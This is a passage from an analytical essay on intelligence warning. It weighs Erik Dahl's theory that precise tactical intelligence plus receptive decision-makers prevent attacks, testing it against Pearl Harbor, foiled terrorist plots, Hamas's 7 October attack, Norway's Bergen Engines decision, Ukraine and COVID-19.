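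Imagine a minister who is certain to lose his job if he orders an expensive call-up and no attack follows. If he does nothing and an attack comes, he has an even chance of keeping his job, because others will share the blame. To have the best chance of keeping it, he should order the call-up only if the chance of an attack is above two in three. For the public, the nationwide alert in the earlier example was worth its cost at a one-in-six chance of attack.

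## The evidence that specific warning prevents attacks

A specific warning makes precautions less burdensome, which gives officials a better reason to take them. Only the historical record can show whether officials usually take them and whether attacks fail as a result. Scholars have argued about that record since the first major study of Pearl Harbor.

### Signals and noise

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter asked how Japan's attack could have surprised a government that knew so much about Japan. She borrowed two terms from communications engineering. A signal is a piece of evidence that points to a particular danger, and noise is the mass of irrelevant or misleading evidence around it. She argued that American officials had plenty of signals in 1941 but could not pick them out until after the attack, because other evidence pointed just as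 plausibly to attacks elsewhere.

Proctor treats her book as the start of the tradition of intelligence case studies. Many people later explained the September 11 attacks similarly, saying the agencies had the information but failed to "connect the dots". In *Preventing Terrorist Attacks*, a 2008 Belfer Center policy brief, Erik Dahl calls this the conventional wisdom and says it is wrong. Dahl was a US Navy intelligence officer for 21 years before he became a scholar.

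Dahl accepts that investigators nearly always find earlier warnings after a disaster. In *Interview with Assoc. Prof. Erik J. Dahl* (2024), in a Turkish intelligence journal, he says these are too often long-term warnings about the big picture, which are the wrong kind. In his view, officials before Pearl Harbor mainly lacked precise intelligence about the attack. According to an E-International Relations article, he found mostly strategic warnings, along with several tactical ones about possible hostile action around Hawaii.

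Some of the best evidence for Dahl's argument comes from Japanese naval messages that nobody translated until 1945. In a volume of the *United States Cryptologic History* series, Parker found that these messages revealed Japan's war plans, its exercises before the attack and the creation of a huge carrier strike force. American analysts could not read the messages at the time, so they had not overlooked these signals in the noise.

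But officers did not need those messages to see that Hawaii was a possible target, since the navy had rehearsed such an attack in its own war games. Wohlstetter and Dahl are therefore partly explaining different things. No analyst could have worked out the date from the available evidence, which supports Dahl, but a good one could have told the commanders in Hawaii that an air raid was a serious possibility. If Grabo is right that a 10% chance would have justified dispersing the fleet, that warning would have been enough to act on. Dahl claims that officials seldom act on such warnings, whether or not they should.

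### Dahl's two conditions

Dahl's theory of preventive action, set out in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), is that governments prevent attacks when they have precise, tactical intelligence and decision-makers are receptive to it. In the 2024 interview, he describes receptivity as a close, trusting relationship in which leaders understand what intelligence can do and work with their advisers often enough to listen to them. Strategic warning alone is usually not enough. In his 2008 brief, he went further, writing that more imagination, better strategic intelligence and reorganisation would not prevent future disasters.

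Most studies of surprise examine only failures, so they can't show whether the same faults were present when intelligence succeeded. Dahl compares failures with successes. His main military comparison is between Pearl Harbor and the Battle of Midway, six months later.

After Pearl Harbor, the navy's codebreaking unit in Hawaii, under Commander Joseph Rochefort, worked night and day on JN-25, a Japanese naval code. Rochefort felt personally responsible for having missed the attack, according to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*. Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025) reports that the unit could read only a small part of the messages it intercepted, but by the spring of 1942 it was issuing daily assessments of Japanese positions and intentions. The analysts saw that Japan was preparing a large operation in the central Pacific and the Aleutian Islands.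 They reconstructed the Japanese map grid and concluded that the target, "AF", was Midway. Admiral Chester Nimitz, the American commander, believed them, and his carriers were waiting when the Japanese fleet arrived.

For terrorism, Dahl compares two plots in New York in 1993. In February, Islamist extremists bombed the World Trade Center. A few months later, the FBI stopped a plan to bomb the United Nations headquarters, a federal building and the Lincoln and Holland tunnels. It had an informant in the group, and agents arrested the men in a Queens safehouse while they were mixing fuel and fertiliser. In his 2008 brief, Dahl points out that the same agencies had failed to prevent the first bombing, so poor organisation can hardly explain the difference. He attributes the later success to precise intelligence and to the shock of the first attack, which led police to look for similar groups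 and senior officials to listen to what the police found.

In both comparisons the success came a few months after the failure. The disaster made the agencies collect better intelligence and made officials more willing to believe it, so it is impossible to tell how much each change mattered. Midway also differed in that the United States was already at war, and Nimitz did not have to worry about provoking Japan or alarming the public by moving his ships.

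The 1998 bombings of the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, another of Dahl's main cases, don't follow this pattern because they came five years after the success in New York. Intelligence officials knew that al-Qaeda was hostile, but this knowledge was not a specific warning that the embassies could act on. Dahl also includes the September 11 attacks, which came after the president had received a general warning in his daily brief.

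Dahl then tests the theory on nine shorter cases, from the outbreak of the Korean War to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Herman Reinhold, a US Air Force officer who reviewed the book for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, found these too cursory to add much. Dahl considers them only from the American side. He asks why the United States did not foresee the 1973 war, for example, but does not ask whether Israel's leaders were receptive to their own intelligence. Reinhold also doubts that President Lyndon Johnson could have stopped the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, however good his intelligence was. This suggests that prevention has a third requirement, which is that officials must be able to do something effective.

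### What the failed plots have in common

Dahl's largest body of evidence is a list of 176 unsuccessful terrorist plots and attacks against American targets between 1987 and October 2010. He compiled it in *The Plots that Failed* (2011) from press reports, government statements and court records. He counted a plot as unsuccessful if nobody carried it out, or if the attackers killed none of their intended victims and caused no significant destruction.

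In 15 cases the terrorists attempted an attack and failed. In nine they gave up the plan themselves, and in 24 Dahl could not establish what happened. Police, intelligence services or other outsiders stopped the remaining 128. Dahl recorded what helped to stop each of these, sometimes listing more than one factor.

| What helped to stop the plot | Plots in the United States (89) | Plots overseas (39) |
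|---|---|---|
| Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public | 66 | 14 |
| Intercepted communications | 11 | 6 |
| Chance encounters with police or other officers | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence or security operations abroad | 7 | 22 |
| Interrogation of prisoners | 7 | 4 |
| Other police work | 6 | 2 |
| Public threats by the plotters | 5 | 0 |

Informants, undercover agents or public tips helped stop about three-quarters of the domestic plots. Dahl concludes that authorities usually succeed because someone tells them what the plotters are doing, and seldom because an analyst links subtle clues. In a later report, *Assessing the Effectiveness of the Department of Homeland Security*, he again found that ordinary law enforcement had stopped the vast majority of unsuccessful attacks.

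One of his examples is a plot against Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. In January 2006 a group of men took a videotape to an electronics shop to have it copied onto a DVD. An employee saw the men on the tape firing what he thought were automatic rifles. He hesitated overnight, then told his managers and called the police. Local officers passed the video to state officials, who passed it to the FBI. The FBI placed two informants in the group and watched it for 15 months. Agents arrested the men in May 2007, after two of them tried to buy machine guns.

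The case fits the theory well, but no president or cabinet minister had to be receptive. The people who received the tip were already responsible for investigating such tips and had the authority and money to do so. Most of the domestic plots on Dahl's list seem to be like this. They are good evidence that detailed information helps police to stop terrorists, but weaker evidence about what persuades a senior official to change policy or mobilise an army.

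Jamie Sculerati, a retired Air Force colonel who reviewed the book for the same journal as Reinhold, says of Dahl's military cases that commanders are used to uncertainty and may act on incomplete information from a source they trust. Law enforcement officials often set such information aside because they need evidence that will stand up in court. The apparent need for precise warning about terrorism may therefore come partly from the rules police work under.

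Some of the plots might never have become attacks. The "Lackawanna Six", Yemeni-Americans from near Buffalo, had attended an al-Qaeda training camp in Afghanistan in 2001 and met Bin Ladin. But they were not planning an attack when the FBI arrested them in September 2002, and prosecutors found no firm evidence that they had intended to carry one out. Dahl also cites researchers at Syracuse University who found that, in the five years after September 11, only about one in five federal cases against people identified as international terrorists ended in conviction. Defence lawyers often argue that the informants led their clients into crime.

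The Lackawanna case also shows that a specific tip may not convince officials that a threat is urgent. In 2001 the FBI received an unsigned letter naming eight men who had supposedly attended the camp. The FBI was watching the men by June, but its concern grew only after September 11.

### Attacks that leave no plot to count

Dahl acknowledges that he selected only plots that failed, so his data can't rule out that informants and public tips were just as common before attacks that succeeded. Strom, Hollywood and Pope (2016), in *Terrorist Plots Against the United States*, studied 150 completed and foiled plots and looked for clues that investigators had missed before the successful attacks. Dahl later worked on a project called *Comparing failed, foiled, completed, and successful terrorist attacks*. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States*, a research brief from CISAC at Stanford University,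 reports that the project covered 121 plots in the United States and 314 in allied countries between 1993 and 2017. These samples are better for testing whether specific warning raises the odds of prevention.

Looking only at failed plots is less of a problem for testing whether specific warning is necessary, because that test requires checking whether the authorities had a specific warning before each prevented attack. On Dahl's figures, they sometimes did not. A chance encounter or other police work helped to stop up to 17 of the 128 plots, including Ahmed Ressam's plan to bomb Los Angeles airport. Specific intelligence is the usual way to stop a plot that is under way, but governments sometimes stop one without it.

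A more serious problem is that general warning may prevent attacks before a plot exists. A government that expects terrorism might tighten visa rules, guard its embassies or restrict the sale of explosives. If would-be attackers then give up or never enter the country, there is no plot for Dahl to count. In an invented example, such measures deter 60 attacks before anyone starts to plan them, and informants expose another 30. A list of foiled plots would include only those 30, so specific intelligence would seem to have prevented all the attacks that were averted, although it prevented only a third of the 90.

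Dahl's nine abandoned plots are slight evidence of this effect. In one, the al-Qaeda operative Iyman Faris considered destroying the Brooklyn Bridge and decided against it. If the bridge's security deterred him, an existing precaution prevented that attack. Nobody knows how many people gave up at an earlier stage, and officials have an interest in claiming that there were many. But Dahl's evidence does not support his stronger claim that better strategic intelligence would not prevent disasters, because his method could hardly have detected cases where it did.

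### Can anyone measure receptivity in advance?

If a researcher calls officials receptive because they acted on a warning, the theory becomes true by definition, because every ignored warning counts as evidence that officials were unreceptive. To avoid this, the researcher has to judge receptivity from facts that existed before the outcome.

Dahl's definition makes this possible in principle, because a researcher could find out how often leaders met their intelligence advisers, whether they had trained together, and how they had treated earlier warnings from the same people. But his 2011 article records only how each plot came to fail. It has no score for how specific the warning was or how receptive officials were. The definitions in START (2017), a University of Maryland document on the later project, would not fill this gap either. They classify a plot as "foiled" if someone intervened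 and "failed" if the plotters made a mistake or changed their minds.

Readers of the case studies rely largely on Dahl's judgement, and two reviewers have understood it differently. According to Reinhold, Dahl found that the Americans at Pearl Harbor lacked tactical intelligence and also reacted poorly to what they had. Sculerati reports that Dahl found the information available and properly presented before both Pearl Harbor and Midway, and that the main difference was whether commanders would listen. If reviewers of the same chapter disagree about whether specific intelligence was missing, the theory needs clearer rules for deciding.

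Proctor's review of Grønning and Stenslie's casebook offers independent support. Proctor judges that none of the 16 cases contradicts Dahl's findings and that they generally support his emphasis on tactical warning and receptivity. The cases have some advantages over Dahl's because they come from several countries, date from 2006 to 2023, and include successes as well as failures.

But the 16 cases are not much of a test of the theory. Several of the casebook's contributors cite Dahl, and the editors drew on his book for their definitions, so they were looking at events partly in his terms. Some cases, such as the 2008 financial crisis and the 2022 floods in Pakistan, involved no enemy whose plot someone could uncover. Proctor also says that the contributors relied on public information, which often doesn't reveal what the intelligence services knew or when. That makes it hard to establish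 how specific a warning was.

Proctor himself adds that strategic warning can be highly effective, as the Norwegian company sale shows. Russia's invasion of Ukraine poses a different problem for Dahl's theory, because it went ahead despite detailed warnings that Washington believed. The theory can explain this only if specific warning and receptivity make prevention possible without guaranteeing it. That reading is reasonable, and it leaves room for Reinhold's point about having the means to act.

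### What Israel knew before 7 October 2023

Dahl could not have built his theory around the Hamas attack on southern Israel, which happened ten years after his book, so the attack is a useful test of it. The attackers killed 1,163 people and took 251 to Gaza, according to Quillette's *The Perfect Failure* (2025).

In 2022, Israeli intelligence obtained Hamas's plan for a large attack, which it called "Jericho Wall". Itai Shapira, a retired colonel in Israeli military intelligence, reports in *Early Warning Revisited* (2025) that intelligence officials considered the plan "imaginary". He draws partly on the army's own investigations, which it published in February 2025. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, adds that the officials did not pass the plan to the relevant military planners. The army's southern command, which was responsible for Gaza, apparently never updated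 its defences to meet such an attack.

In July 2023 an Israeli analyst reported that Hamas was training to carry out at least part of the plan. According to Wirtz, this warning reached the intelligence officers of units along the border. Soldiers who monitored the border also repeatedly reported that Hamas was studying the fence and rehearsing how to break through it. Senior officers received reports of unusual activity but were told it was ordinary. Dahl says in his interview that some of the last warnings came from women in the surveillance units, whose male superiors did not listen.

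Israel's political leaders received warnings too, but their content is less clear. During 2023, military intelligence and Shin Bet, the domestic security service, told them in writing and in person that Israel's ability to deter its enemies was weakening. Shapira says the agencies apparently did not apply this analysis to Hamas. Amit Sa'ar, the head of research in military intelligence, expected an attack from the north, by Hezbollah and its allies. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later* claims that at least some of the warnings from junior staff reached the prime minister. Wirtz found it unclear whether any civilian officials had seen the plan itself.

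A few days before the attack, Israeli intelligence still estimated that Hamas could break through the border in only a few places. More worrying signs appeared during the night of 6 October. Senior military and intelligence officials met twice to discuss them but issued no definite warning. The units guarding the border were at half strength because of a religious holiday. In the morning, Hamas broke through in about 30 places.

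Scholars disagree about whether this was a case of tactical warning. Hanauer and Connell (2024) say that military intelligence had both strategic and tactical warning of a large attack, and they blame senior officials for ignoring analysts. They wrote their study, *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research institute. Shapira says that the intelligence services failed to provide strategic, operational or tactical warning. Bard writes in *The Israel-Hamas War* that Israel has said there was no sign that a sophisticated attack was imminent.

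These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Junior analysts and border soldiers had detailed information and raised the alarm, but the intelligence services as institutions never warned the government that Hamas was about to invade. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, objects to classifying warning cases simply as successes or failures. October 2023 is a good example of why, because the services obtained the plan but failed at interpretation and communication.

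### Does the case refute Dahl?

Israel had much more specific information in 2023 than the United States had in August 2001. It knew who might attack, roughly where and by what method. It did not know the date, so someone applying Dahl's argument strictly could say that Israel also lacked precise tactical warning.

That defence is not very convincing. According to Wirtz, officials did not dispute that Hamas was planning and training, but they doubted that it could get past an alert army. A date might have led them to cancel holiday leave, which would have helped a great deal. But they would probably still have prepared for Hamas to break through at only a few points on the border, because that was the most they thought it could manage. Southern command could also have drawn up a defence against the plan without knowing when Hamas meant to use it.

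The case therefore counts against the idea that officials will act if a warning is detailed enough. Dahl never claimed that, and he describes October 2023 as a problem of receptivity. Evidence for this existed before officials failed to act. They had dismissed the plan as imaginary a year earlier, and for about two years Israeli leaders had said that the fighting of May 2021 had strengthened deterrence. Anyone who examined those statements in September 2023 could have predicted that officials would not believe a warning of invasion from Gaza.

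But the case does not fit Dahl's definition of receptivity very well, because he emphasises trust between leaders and their intelligence advisers, which Israel does not seem to have lacked. Political leaders, generals and intelligence chiefs all agreed that Hamas did not want a war. Shapira cites investigative journalists who concluded that the intelligence services had become "addicted" to their intimate knowledge of Hamas and believed it would struggle to surprise them. More trust between the generals and the intelligence chiefs might only have made everyone more confident in the same mistake. The people who refused to listen were often intelligence officers ignoring their own subordinates.

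Dahl's theory can explain October 2023 if receptivity includes the willingness of senior intelligence officers to hear bad news from junior ones, and openness to a particular message as well as trust in the person giving it. Both changes are sensible, but they make it easier to find a lack of receptivity in any failure. The case supports Dahl's view that receptivity matters, but it doesn't show that he has defined it correctly.

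It also casts doubt on his low opinion of strategic warning. Shapira borrows the Israeli scholar Zvi Lanir's distinction between situational surprise, in which an enemy does something unexpected that still fits the victim's picture of the world, and fundamental surprise, in which that picture proves wrong. He considers the October 2023 attack a fundamental surprise. Israelis believed that earlier military operations had deterred Hamas, that the border barrier would stop a serious raid, and that money from Qatar and permits to work in Israel gave Hamas a reason to keep the peace. Each belief made the evidence of an attack easier to dismiss. Shapira recommends that intelligence officers and commanders use early warning to test such assumptions together, as well as to watch for an attack.

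In the two best-known successes Dahl studied, at Midway and in New York, a recent disaster had already discredited the old assumptions. A government that wants officials to be receptive before the first disaster has to change their minds some other way, and good strategic warning is an obvious candidate. Israel's experience in 2023 suggests that very general warnings may not be enough, since warnings that deterrence was weakening did not make officials reconsider Gaza. They might have reconsidered if the agencies had said plainly that Hamas itself was no longer deterred, but nobody told them that.

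## What general warning has achieved

Dahl judged warnings by whether governments stopped the attack. General warning looks weak by that measure because it seldom identifies a particular plot to stop. The 1996 working group that Davis quotes asked instead whether the country had been at "an appropriate level of readiness". The group thought a country that is well prepared for a general danger but surprised by the particular attack is better off than one that expects the attack but has not prepared.

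This test gives analysts two jobs. They first help officials decide how prepared to be and then, once officials accept a warning, help to find and criticise possible measures. Davis remarks that the reformers of the 1990s mostly overlooked the idea. Some reformers may have disliked the second job, which is close to giving policy advice.

The test's weak point is the word "appropriate", which sets no upper limit on preparation. After a disaster, almost any level of readiness looks too low. Davis points out that money and attention spent on a threat that never arrives are not available for one that does. The cost-loss rule helps officials judge how much preparation is too much, but only where they can roughly quantify the danger.

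### Measures that need no date or target

A general warning seldom justifies a costly alert, but it can justify lasting measures that are useful even when the date and target are unknown. A parliament can pass a law, a health service can stock masks, and a government can write a plan, pay for more analysts or open an office for a problem that nobody was responsible for before. Such measures may take years to set up, but most cost little to maintain.

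One minister can often order an alert, but a law needs the agreement of several ministries and a legislature whose members mostly cannot read secret reports. Public warnings are therefore more useful than secret ones for getting laws passed.

Norway responded to warnings about hostile investment with a range of measures that did not require anyone to name a suspect company first. Monica Mæland, the justice minister, described them to the Norwegian parliament in a speech printed in Stortinget's *Redegjørelse av justis- og beredskapsministeren om planlagt salg av Bergen Engines AS* (2021). The government had rewritten the Security Act and proposed a register of companies' real owners. It had also told the National Security Authority to publish an annual overview of foreign ownership, and had commissioned research on how similar countries handled the problem. It was seeking cooperation with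 the European Union on screening investments.

### How Norway stopped the sale of Bergen Engines

Proctor's review places the Norwegian case in 2022, but the Ministry of Justice and Public Security's press release, *Government blocks sale of Bergen Engines* (2021), is dated 26 March 2021. DW's *Norway prevents sale of Rolls-Royce subsidiary to Russia* (2021) reported the decision on 23 March, when Mæland announced it.

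Norway's intelligence and security services gave the general warning that several states used investments and takeovers to obtain strategic technology, or to learn about emergency plans and critical infrastructure. The Police Security Service added in its public assessment that a series of purchases could be harmful even if each one looked harmless. Opposition members told parliament that the services had been giving such warnings for years.

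Parliament passed the new Security Act in 2018. According to Stortinget's *Innstilling fra utenriks- og forsvarskomiteen om Lov om nasjonal sikkerhet (sikkerhetsloven)*, the government argued that the act was needed because the country faced threats and risks that were changing constantly and fast, a much broader reason than hostile takeovers. Proctor's claim that warnings about acquisitions made the legal framework possible is therefore probably true of only some of the act's provisions.

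Two parts of the act deal with takeovers. Chapter 10 lets the authorities screen the purchase of companies that the government has already placed under the act. Section 2-5, which Mæland called a safety valve, lets the cabinet stop any planned activity that carries a "not insignificant" risk to national security, if the order is necessary, suitable and proportionate.

Bergen Engines, a Rolls-Royce subsidiary with 650 employees, made engines for ships and power plants. Norwegian coast guard vessels and several allied navies used them. But the ownership rules did not apply to the company because nobody had placed it under the act (Ministry of Justice and Public Security, *NSM notifies Rolls-Royce that it is considering blocking the sale*, 2021).

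On 15 December 2020 Rolls-Royce told the Norwegian foreign ministry that it might sell the company to TMH, a Russian-controlled group best known for making trains. The ministry treated this as a question of export control, although export rules cannot stop the sale of a company. It passed the message to the justice and trade ministries, but not to the defence ministry. The intelligence services also heard about it. Defence officials looked at the sale in January, but they mainly considered the safety of Norway's own military vessels, which they thought other precautions could protect. The National Security Authority also saw too little reason to intervene. On 29 January the foreign ministry told Rolls-Royce that Norway would not stop the sale.

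Rolls-Royce announced the sale on 4 February. The same day, someone who knew the intelligence ship *Marjata* wrote to the prime minister's office that Bergen Engines had supplied and maintained the ship's engines, and that somebody ought to check whether the sale affected national security. Reporters at the newspaper Bergens Tidende were meanwhile trying to find out who the buyer was. *Salget av Bergen Engines* (Flaaten, Støren and colleagues, 2022) describes how they traced the buyer's ownership through company records in Cyprus to two Russian billionaires. On TMH's website they found a 2017 staff magazine in which the company said it was helping to revive the Russian fleet.

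Ministers played the matter down for weeks. The trade ministry said it should not interfere in a deal between two commercial parties. The defence minister compared the engines to the Home Guard's Volkswagen pickups, and on 1 March he wrote to parliament that the act's ownership rules did not cover the company. The government's security committee first discussed the sale the next day. On 8 March the National Security Authority warned Rolls-Royce that the government might block the sale. The government did so on 26 March under section 2-5, the first time Norway had used the act to stop a takeover.

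In January officials had asked what the Russians might learn about Norwegian ships. By March they were asking the better question of what the Russians would gain for their own ships. They would gain engines and technology that Russia had struggled to obtain since the sanctions of 2014.

The government insists that it would have stopped the sale even without the press. Mæland told parliament that officials had worked on the case continuously since mid-January. The services' assessments are secret, so outsiders cannot check the claim, but it is hard to reconcile with the message of 29 January. In May parliament formally criticised the government's handling of the case. The majority doubted whether the government would have caught the problem without the opposition, the newspaper and an outside tip. The reporters have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but a later white paper from the Ministry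 of Justice and Public Security also says that the sale was stopped after "considerable political and media attention".

The general warning helped give Norway a legal power, but it did not make the officials who read the message in December think about the Russian navy. The specific warnings that are publicly known came from the seller, a private tip and a newspaper. The power was useful because its drafters had made it broad enough to cover a company that nobody had thought to list. Two years later the government proposed letting the ordinary rules cover more companies too, in a justice ministry bill, Justis- og beredskapsdepartementet's *Endringer i sikkerhetsloven (eierskapskontroll og lovens virkeområde)* (2023).

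### Ikani's three dimensions

Ikani's scale, which grades three dimensions of warning separately, describes the Norwegian case more accurately than simply calling it a success or a failure. The analytical dimension is whether the services understood the threat accurately and in time. The process dimension is whether the warning reached people who could act on it. The political dimension is whether those people took it seriously and judged it on its merits, even if they then rejected it. Each dimension has five grades: full success, near success, moderate success or failure, significant failure and complete failure.

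For a warning to succeed fully, officials must receive it while it is still useful, believe it, understand what it predicts and realise that it is their job to consider a response. A warning can meet these conditions even if the disaster still happens.

Ikani did not grade the Norwegian sale. Her definitions suggest a moderate grade for analysis, since the services were right about takeovers in general but their first assessments of this one were too narrow. The process also seems to merit a moderate grade, because the prime minister learned from the newspaper who was buying the company. The political response was slow but came in time and worked, so it perhaps deserves a grade of near success.

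### Ukraine in 2022

The American warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine were too detailed to show much about how officials treat general warnings, but they are a good test of what early warning can achieve, because governments had months to change policy. Ikani considers the case a success for the United States, even though Russia still invaded, because the Biden administration fully accepted the warning.

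The warning let governments begin planning sanctions before the invasion, and the director of the CIA flew to Moscow to deliver it in person, according to the former intelligence officer who wrote about the case for The Cipher Brief. But governments imposed the heaviest sanctions and sent most of the weapons only after the invasion began, and the Western alliance strengthened its forces only in response to the war.

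The former officer treats all of this as a failure to act on the warning. That seems too harsh about the sanctions, because threatened sanctions can deter only until governments impose them. The delay in sending weapons is harder to defend, since Ukraine could have used them on the first day. So the warning does well on Ikani's scale but less well by the test of readiness, because Ukraine and its supporters were probably less prepared than several months' notice allowed.

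France and Germany did not believe the warning. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to make a difficult journey out by land. Copple attributes this disbelief to French and German views of Putin. Ikani adds that they distrusted the Americans, who had been wrong about Iraq two decades earlier and surprised by the fall of Kabul months before. A French insider recalled that his side considered American intelligence "prone to political manipulation".

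The American intelligence error over Iraq gave allies a better reason to doubt later warnings than the error over Kabul did. American agencies had reported weapons in Iraq that did not exist, so allies had some grounds to discount another warning. In Kabul, the Americans had underestimated the danger. If a service tends to miss threats, other governments have more reason to listen when it does warn of one.

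European governments had also dismissed warnings before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, one of the three cases Ikani grades. In October 2013 the EU's delegation in Moscow warned that Russia might use Crimea to punish Ukraine for signing an agreement with the EU. The EU's consulate in Crimea later reported troop movements. The Polish and Swedish foreign ministers repeatedly warned their colleagues, but many considered them "Russia hawks" and assumed they were exaggerating. Several governments also had energy ties with Russia to protect. But economic interest cannot be the whole explanation, because only 14% of 905 international relations scholars polled just before the intervention thought it likely.

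### COVID-19

Britain had excellent general warning of a pandemic. The government placed a major health catastrophe in the top tier of its national security risks in 2010, and a pandemic was still near the top of the list in 2018. In 2016 the government held two exercises to test its preparations. The report on one exercise concluded that the preparations were not sufficient for a severe pandemic.

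Officials had responded to the danger by writing a plan in 2011, but it was for influenza. In the 2018 assessment, pandemic influenza scored five out of five for impact, while a newly identified infectious disease scored three. People with the coronavirus could infect others for longer than people with influenza, and more often without showing symptoms. Doctors could also adapt existing antiviral drugs for influenza, but not for the new virus. Ikani grades the analysis a significant failure because officials relied so heavily on the influenza model.

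She rates the process a complete failure. Scientists had no structured way to advise ministers, and departments shared information badly, a problem the 2016 exercise had already identified. She rates the political side a significant failure because ministers delayed measures out of concern for the economy and public opinion.

Her single grade for analysis covers two different tasks. The first was foreseeing that a pandemic might come, which the government's risk assessors had done for a decade. The second was working out how this virus would spread, which officials and scientists were slow to do. On readiness, the long-range warning was good, but the preparations did not match it.

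US intelligence agencies gave "ominous" warnings in January and February 2020, according to Washington Post reporting that Responsible Statecraft cites. They said that the virus was a global danger and that China was understating the outbreak, but they did not predict when the virus would reach the United States. By then it was too late for many of the measures that suit a general warning, because governments cannot build large stockpiles or train many more nurses in a few weeks. The measures they could still take, such as closing businesses, were extremely expensive and much more like those taken in an alert.

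Erik Dahl's 2023 book on the pandemic is subtitled *Why Warning Was Not Enough*. In Britain, even ten years' warning was not enough. The Norwegian law and the British plan both responded to a general danger, but the law allowed for a case its drafters could not foresee, while the plan prepared mainly for influenza. In terms of the cost-loss rule, the plan removed less of the risk than the planners had hoped, though it is easier to write a law that covers many dangers than to buy a medicine that treats many diseases.

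### Where each warning broke down

Ikani's remaining case, Russia's interference in the 2016 American election, shows how a precise warning can fail to bring prompt action. Dutch intelligence had broken into the network of a Russian hacking group and into a security camera in its corridor. In 2015 the Dutch told the Americans that the group was inside the computers of the Democratic National Committee, the Democratic party's governing body. An FBI agent telephoned the committee that September, and the switchboard put him through to the help desk. The employee who eventually spoke to him was not sure he was from the FBI. The committee did not cooperate fully until June 2016, and a month later WikiLeaks published 20,000 of its emails.

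The table gives Ikani's grades for her three cases. The grades in the last three rows are inferred from her definitions or, for Washington, from her overall verdict.

| Case | Analytical | Process | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, Britain | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Election interference, United States, 2016 | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate |
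| Crimea, European Union, 2014 | Moderate | Near success | Significant failure |
| Engine company sale, Norway, 2021 (inferred) | Moderate | Moderate | Near success |
| Ukraine, Washington, 2022 (inferred) | Full success | Full success | Full success |
| Ukraine, Paris and Berlin, 2022 (inferred) | Significant failure | Near success | Significant failure |

The grades are judgements, and another scholar might well change several by a step. Ikani chose her cases partly because they vary across the three dimensions, and did not intend them for comparison, so the table cannot show which kind of breakdown is most common. It does show that warnings can fail at different points. A better intelligence service, for example, would have made little difference to the Democrats' help desk, and a faster procedure would not have made the Polish foreign minister more believable to his colleagues.

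### What the successes share

General warning has had few successes. Norway's is the only one of these cases where it led to a lasting measure that officials later used to stop a specific threat. Washington's response to the warning about Ukraine was a partial success. In October 1973, Elazar responded sensibly to an uncertain danger by reinforcing the Israeli front lines.

In all three cases, people with the authority to act could do something useful before they were certain, with drawbacks they could accept. Elazar could move tanks without calling up the reserves. American officials could plan sanctions without imposing them. The Norwegian government could block a sale worth 150 million euros, according to gCaptain's *Norway Blocks Bergen Engines Sale to Russians*, and leave Rolls-Royce free to find another buyer, which it later did in England. More specific information also arrived while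 there was still time to use it, so none of these officials had to rely on a general warning alone.

Other successes may have gone unrecorded. Davis noted in 2002 that neither the CIA's analysts nor their critics kept a scorecard of strategic warnings that had worked. If Norwegian officials had placed Bergen Engines under the Security Act in 2019, TMH might never have made an offer, and no scholar would have written a case study about it. But there may also be unrecorded waste, because nobody has counted the laws, offices and stockpiles that governments created after a general warning and never needed.

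## How warnings are written and tied to responses

Officials who receive only a general warning often can't respond as sensibly as Elazar did in October 1973, because nobody has told them what would make the danger more urgent or what they could usefully do in the meantime. Intelligence analysts have methods for providing both kinds of information.

### Linchpins, triggers and signposts

The CIA adopted its standard method after it failed to foresee Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Its analysts had assumed that Iraq was too exhausted to fight, and had hardly examined that assumption. Doug MacEachin, who ran the agency's analytic directorate from 1993 to 1995, blamed the way analysts worked. According to Davis, he complained of a "predictions sweepstake", in which analysts competed to control the final verdict instead of examining how sound the argument for it was.

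MacEachin's alternative became known as linchpin analysis. The analyst first picks the factors most likely to decide the outcome (the linchpins) and states them openly. She says how good the evidence for each one is, and where she has only an assumption based on past practice. She then looks for triggers (plausible events that could invalidate a linchpin) and lists signposts (early signs that the judgement needs revising).

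In his 2003 paper, Davis works through an invented case. Analysts believe that a friendly government in country X is safe for now because its security forces are loyal. An analyst testing that belief asks whether public anger over a worsening economy matters more than that loyalty. She also asks whether the forces are as loyal as they look, since collectors may have missed growing populism among junior officers, who might refuse to put down a riot. Possible triggers include exposed corruption, a truce between rival populist leaders and a breakdown in the food supply. As signposts, she watches informal newsletters, internet commentary, church sermons and the price of rice, which affects the mood of the public, including junior officers' families.

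An official who reads only that country X is stable has no reason to act, but one who reads the longer version can ask the embassy to report on rice prices and check its evacuation plan. Similarly, if analysts had written down their assumption about Iraq, someone might have asked whether a shortage of money, for example, could drive an exhausted country to war.

By 2002 the CIA was teaching the method to all its new analysts, but analysts did not always use it. In May 1998 a new Indian government tested nuclear weapons, as it had promised in its election campaign, and the CIA did not expect it to act so quickly. Admiral David Jeremiah and the CIA's inspector general each reviewed the agency's work afterwards, and Davis reports that both found analysts and managers still paid too little attention to testing assumptions. The inspector general thought that pressure for speed, brevity and decisive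 judgements made this harder. Davis does not compare how well warnings written this way and ordinary warnings performed, so the argument for the method rests mainly on common sense.

According to Davis's summary, Donald Rumsfeld's 1998 commission on ballistic missiles also wanted analysts to tell officials how serious a threat would be if the analysts' main assumptions were wrong. This is useful because an official can reasonably take a precaution against an unlikely threat only if he knows how much damage it could do.

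### What makes a good indicator

Some agencies use "signpost" and others "indicator" to mean much the same thing. The Pentagon's Defense Warning Network tells its analysts to begin by describing what is normal so they can recognise departures from it. Proctor found that most published criteria for a good indicator can be reduced to six qualities. The table lists each as a question with an example, mostly from cases Copple describes.

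| Quality | Question for the analyst | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timely | Will it appear early enough for officials to respond? | Russia set up field hospitals near Ukraine only days before invading, too late for most preparations. |
| Observable | Can anyone detect it? | Japan's fleet kept radio silence on its way to Hawaii. |
| Valid | Does it really go with the threat? | Israel watched Egypt's airfields, but Egypt planned to begin with a ground attack. |
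| Reliable | Would different observers report the same thing? | Observers can agree on the price of rice more easily than on the mood of an army. |
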